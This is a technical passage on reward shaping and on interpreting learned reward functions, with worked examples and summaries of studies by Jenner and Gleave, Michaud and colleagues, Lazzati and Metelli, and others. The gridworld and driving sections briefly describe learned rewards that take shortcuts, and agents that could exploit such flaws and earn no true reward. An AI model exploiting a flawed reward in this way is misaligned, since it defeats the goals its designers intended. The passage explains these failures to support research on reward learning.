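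r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

(Most papers write Φ for the potential, but here Φ already stands for the feature totals of a trajectory.) When the agent enters a state it gains that state's discounted potential, and when it leaves it loses the same amount. Over T steps everything in between cancels, and the total changes by

γᵀψ(s_T) − ψ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. In tasks that end, we have to set the potential of the final states to zero. Either way, only −ψ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices can't affect the state it starts in, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the best policy is still the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as credit assigned to each state, which every trajectory from that state then loses.

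Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates with its conditions. If a change to transition rewards preserves the best policies for every environment and every original reward, it must be potential shaping, apart from adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

Here is an example with four states in a row, A, B, C and D. The agent can move one state left or right, and in A it can also stay where it is. Arriving at D earns 1 and ends the task, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D.

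| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.3 |
| A to B | 0 | −1.2 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.7 |
| B to C | 0 | −1.1 |
| C to B | 0 | 0.8 |
| C to D | 1 | 0 |

Every value has changed. In each state, the move with the higher shaped reward is now the one that doesn't lead towards D, and a reader of this column would probably expect the agent to avoid D. The totals show otherwise:

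| Plan from C | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to D | 1 | 0 |
| Go back to B, then to D | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Alternate between C and B forever | 0 | −1 |

Each shaped total is lower than the original by exactly 1, the potential of C, so going straight to D is still best.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that every step of a loop can earn a positive shaping reward. For example, if every state except D has a potential of −10, shaping adds 1 to every step that doesn't end the task, and an agent that loops forever collects a discounted total of 10. Looping still brings no advantage, because an agent that goes to D also gets 10 from shaping, since the step into D adds 0 − (−10) = 10.

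### Curves that are really about where the car ends up

Something similar can happen in the driving reward. The car's velocity along the road is v sin θ. If the learned feature contained this term, the term's sum over a clip would depend only on how far the car traveled along the road. The heading curve would still have a peak at 90°, as if the driver cared about heading at every moment.

The term v cos θ, the car's sideways velocity, works the same way. On a heading curve at a positive speed, it favours veering right, but its sum over a clip depends only on how far to the right the car ends up. So a learned feature that seems to favour turning right could reflect a preference for finishing in a lane further to the right.

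Unlike true potential shaping, these terms can change which clip is best, because the clips end in different places and nothing sets the final potential to zero. For the same reason, the drivers' answers contain some evidence about these terms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a shared constant, determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential. The other is any change to the reward on transitions that the agent can never reach.

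### Removing shaping before plotting

If many rewards are equivalent, we can plot the one that is easiest to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) train a potential to make the shaped reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity they use is the average absolute reward, which is low when most rewards are near zero. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which is low when the reward varies smoothly over time.

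In the four-state example, the average absolute reward over the six moves is 0.17 for the original and 0.68 for the shaped version. The lowest possible average is 0.07, which comes from potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C, the best totals an agent can earn from those states. With these potentials, every move towards D has a reward of 0. The reward is −0.08 for staying in A, −0.17 for going from B to A and −0.19 for going from C to B. This reward differs from the original but is even easier to read, because each value shows how much total reward the agent loses by making that move instead of the best one.

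Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a gridworld, a simulated board of 10 by 10 squares on which an agent moves from square to square. On their maps, a circle in each square shows the reward for staying there, and four triangles show the rewards for leaving in each direction.

In one task, the reward was 1 on a goal square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. The researchers shaped this reward in three ways, using the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials. The shaped maps were hard to understand, especially the random one. After preprocessing, all three looked close to the original. In a second task, the original reward favoured a diagonal path to the goal. Shaping mostly hid the path, and preprocessing recovered a map similar to the original.

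Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some on a program's choices between trajectories and others on demonstrations by a trained agent. The rewards learned from choices still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal square was somewhat easier to see. The rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. If a learned reward were just a shaped version of the true one, the method should have been able to recover something simple, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learned rewards contained real errors.

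Equivalent rewards can also differ in how easy they are to learn from. Shaping can speed up or slow down trial-and-error training, so agents trained for a limited time on the shaped and unshaped rewards may behave differently.

### How large the difference can be

The study by Kim and colleagues shows how much shaping can matter in rewards fitted to people. One of their methods, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a network to distinguish a person's actions from those of an artificial policy, and trains the policy to make this difficult. The network contains a reward r and a potential, which combine into a shaped reward f as above.

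For each of the 52 people in the pedestrian task, the researchers computed r and f at every recorded step and correlated them. In one training run, the median correlation was 0.805 and the lowest was 0.344. The shaping term's variance, as a share of the variance of f, had a median of 41% and ranged from 19% to 108% across people. It can exceed 100% because the shaping term and the reward partly cancel. For the person with the lowest correlation, plots of r and f could look like the rewards of two different people, even though both have the same best policy.

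Training AIRL without the potential didn't significantly change how much probability the model gave to people's actions in new episodes. On the pedestrian task, the rewards learned with and without the potential had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about 0.85 for two runs of the same method with different random seeds.

The 41% isn't reliable evidence about the people, because Kim and colleagues' model lets the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and the data then don't determine the split between reward and potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives conditions under which AIRL separates the two correctly, up to a constant. The true reward and the network's reward must both depend only on the state, and the state and action must fully determine the next state. The data must also cover enough transitions, and training must reach an exact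 solution.

### All the rewards that fit

Shaping is one reason feedback can't single out a reward, a problem called partial identifiability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to measure its consequences. They call the set of all rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set. If a driver picks clip A over clip B, and we assume the driver makes no mistakes, we can rule out every reward that gives B a higher total. If we somehow knew that the driver picks A exactly 73% of the time, only rewards that give A a total about 1 higher than B's would remain.

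More answers shrink the feasible set, but it usually still contains many rewards. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and use it as if it were the true reward.

How much this matters depends on what we want to do with the reward, so the same 70 answers can be informative enough for one comparison but useless for another. If we want to know how much better one new clip is than another, and the difference in reward ranges from −1 to 3 over the feasible set, the safest estimate is 1, which is wrong by at most 2. For another pair of clips, the range might be 0.9 to 1.1, and the largest possible error is then only 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case error of the safest choice the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use.

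Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can also lead to different behavior when the environment changes. In the four-state example, suppose a second reward also pays 0.05 each time the agent stays in A. Staying there forever is worth 0.5 and walking to D is worth 0.81, so the agent walks to D under either reward. Adding five states between A and D lowers the value of walking to 0.48, so an agent with the second reward now stays in A, while an agent with the original reward still walks to D. This could never happen if the rewards differed only by potential shaping, which preserves the best policy in every environment.

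In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli study this problem for rewards inferred from demonstrations. They argue that picking any reward that fits is too optimistic, while planning for the worst one can be too cautious. As a compromise, they plan with the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set.

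### A strange reward that worked anyway

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed how much a reward can differ from the intended one without harming behaviour. They trained networks on transitions from an expert agent to predict the true reward in simple games. This is easier than learning from human choices because the networks receive the correct reward for every transition.

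Their first tool was a gradient map, which shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input at one state. For a reward with four inputs, it would contain the slopes of the four response curves at the anchor point. A gradient map covers all the inputs at once, which is useful when the input is an image, but it doesn't show the effect of larger changes.

The first game was a gridworld shown as a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent got a reward of 1 for covering it. The network received images from before and after each move. To compute the reward as the game does, the network would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers that spot in the second.

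The gradient maps showed that the network responded mainly to the second image. The researchers therefore guessed that it had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This works perfectly in the training data because the only goal block disappears from view when the agent covers it.

To test the guess, they constructed images that never occur in the game:

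| Constructed situation | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. In the third, many visible goals push the network's output far below 0, so the network does more than detect whether any goal is visible. It penalises visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one.

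The researchers then built a version of the game with a goal in both corners. The network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. The true rewards are 1 and 0, but the learned reward was still higher for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. Agents trained on it earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the correct one, both in the original game and in the new version.

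The shortcut would fail in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward.

### The Atari results

The researchers also trained reward networks for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, in which the true reward is 1 whenever the player scores. Single pixels matter little in these larger images, so the researchers used occlusion maps instead of gradient maps. They blurred one region of the image at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed.

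The network responded most to the ball in Breakout and to the score display in Seaquest. The Seaquest display changes at the moment the player earns a point, while the Breakout display changes one step too late to be useful. When the researchers removed the score from the images, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's output became much noisier, as the maps had suggested.

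They then trained agents on the true rewards and on the learned ones. All the reward networks had learned from images that showed the score.

| Game | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
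| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The learned rewards did much worse here than in the gridworld. But the change in output didn't predict the change in behaviour well. Removing the score lowered the return of agents trained on the learned reward by 37% in Breakout, where the output hadn't changed, and by only 24% in Seaquest, where the output had become noisy. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, so part of each drop isn't due to the learned reward. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

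Michaud and colleagues explain why the size of a change in a reward model's output can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a large positive number changes the output enormously but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the output only slightly, yet send the agent somewhere else. Gradient maps, occlusion maps and response curves measure changes in output without distinguishing those that would change the best policy. Gridworld agents did well on a reward that looked wrong, while Tien and colleagues' robots failed with rewards that predicted choices almost perfectly, so behaviour needs to be checked whether a reward looks wrong or predicts choices well.

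### The best trajectory for each driver

Katz and colleagues made such a check. For each driver, they computed the total reward of each of 10,000 trajectories and kept the trajectory with the highest total. They did this once with the hand-coded features alone and once with the learned feature added.

With the hand-coded features, the best trajectories were almost identical for every driver except user 13, whose car started by moving backward. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied more, and the car stayed on the road and avoided collisions for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was user 3, the only driver for whom the learned feature hadn't improved the predictions. The researchers describe the training for user 3 as unsuccessful.

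If an agent trained by trial and error drives badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault. This check involves no training, so a bad winner means that it scored higher on the reward than the 9,999 others.

Finding good driving in the highest-reward clip proves less than finding bad driving, because a stronger search could find clips with a higher reward and worse driving. If ten steering and acceleration values determine each clip, as in the earlier experiment with this simulator, trying just three settings for each value would take 59,049 trajectories. Suppose one in 100,000 possible clips exploits a flaw in the reward. A random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

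More variation between drivers also doesn't prove better personalisation, since some of the variation may come from training. Repeating the search with each driver's five networks would show how much. The paper describes no test in which drivers watched their own winning trajectory and compared it with the one from the hand-coded features. That comparison would have tested most directly whether the learned feature captured their taste.

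### Changing a whole path

A response curve varies one input and holds the others fixed, even if no car could produce the resulting combination. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, change the agent's actions instead. They take part of a recorded trajectory and have the agent act differently from its first state. The explanation shows both paths and the average reward per state on each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets a reward of 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, which suggests that the reward discourages swerving.

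Because the simulator produces both paths, every state on them can occur. The inputs also change together as they would in reality, and the comparison includes the later effects of an action. But several things change at once, so one pair of paths rarely shows which change caused the difference in reward.

There are countless alternatives to any path, so the researchers scored them on six criteria:

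- a large difference in reward between the two paths
- similarity to the original path
- variety compared with earlier examples
- a starting state where the choice of action matters
- an alternative that an agent trained on this reward might plausibly take
- short paths

They compared three ways of finding alternatives. The most thorough method searches a tree of possible actions for the pair with the best combined score. A faster method makes three deviations from the original path and then follows the trained policy. The third chooses actions at random.

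The test used a gridworld in which the agent rescues people from a burning building and fights the fire. The researchers learned a reward from 1,000 expert trajectories and explained it with pairs of paths. A neural network stood in for the reader of these explanations. It was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards of new ones. Its input for each path was 46 summary numbers, such as the average distance from an object, rather than the path itself.

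The tree search produced the most informative pairs, followed by the faster method, with random paths far behind. The methods that produced better explanations also took longer, at about 15, 5 and 0.04 seconds per pair respectively. The correlation between the predicted and actual rewards was never above 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues mention possible causes, including too few examples, information lost in the summary numbers, and a noisy reward that often gave similar situations different values.

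No people took part, so the result doesn't show how much a person would learn from such pairs. A network can learn from 800 examples with 46 numbers each, but few people would have the patience to study that many. The researchers also tested only one learned reward in one environment.

For the driving reward, we could compare a single pair of paths to check, for example, whether user 1's reward would make a car stay in the bright region beside the red car. Because this reward is a weighted sum of features, we can also split the difference in reward between the two paths into one part per feature. In the invented example below, both paths last ten states and start beside a red car that drives at speed 0.8. On one path, the robot car continues at speed 1 and leaves the bright region after four states. On the other, it slows to 0.8 and stays in the region. The lane and heading features are the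 same on both paths.

| Weighted total | Pass the red car | Stay beside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature | 1.32 | 2.40 | +1.08 |
| Speed | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Collision avoidance | −3.14 | −4.10 | −0.96 |
| All features | −1.82 | −1.90 | −0.08 |

The learned feature scores staying much higher than passing, but the full reward scores passing slightly higher, so the car would drive through the brightest part of the map instead of staying there. The model predicts a 52% chance that passing is preferred. If user 1 watched both clips and clearly preferred staying beside the red car, the reward would be wrong about this choice, even though the learned feature peaks in the right place.
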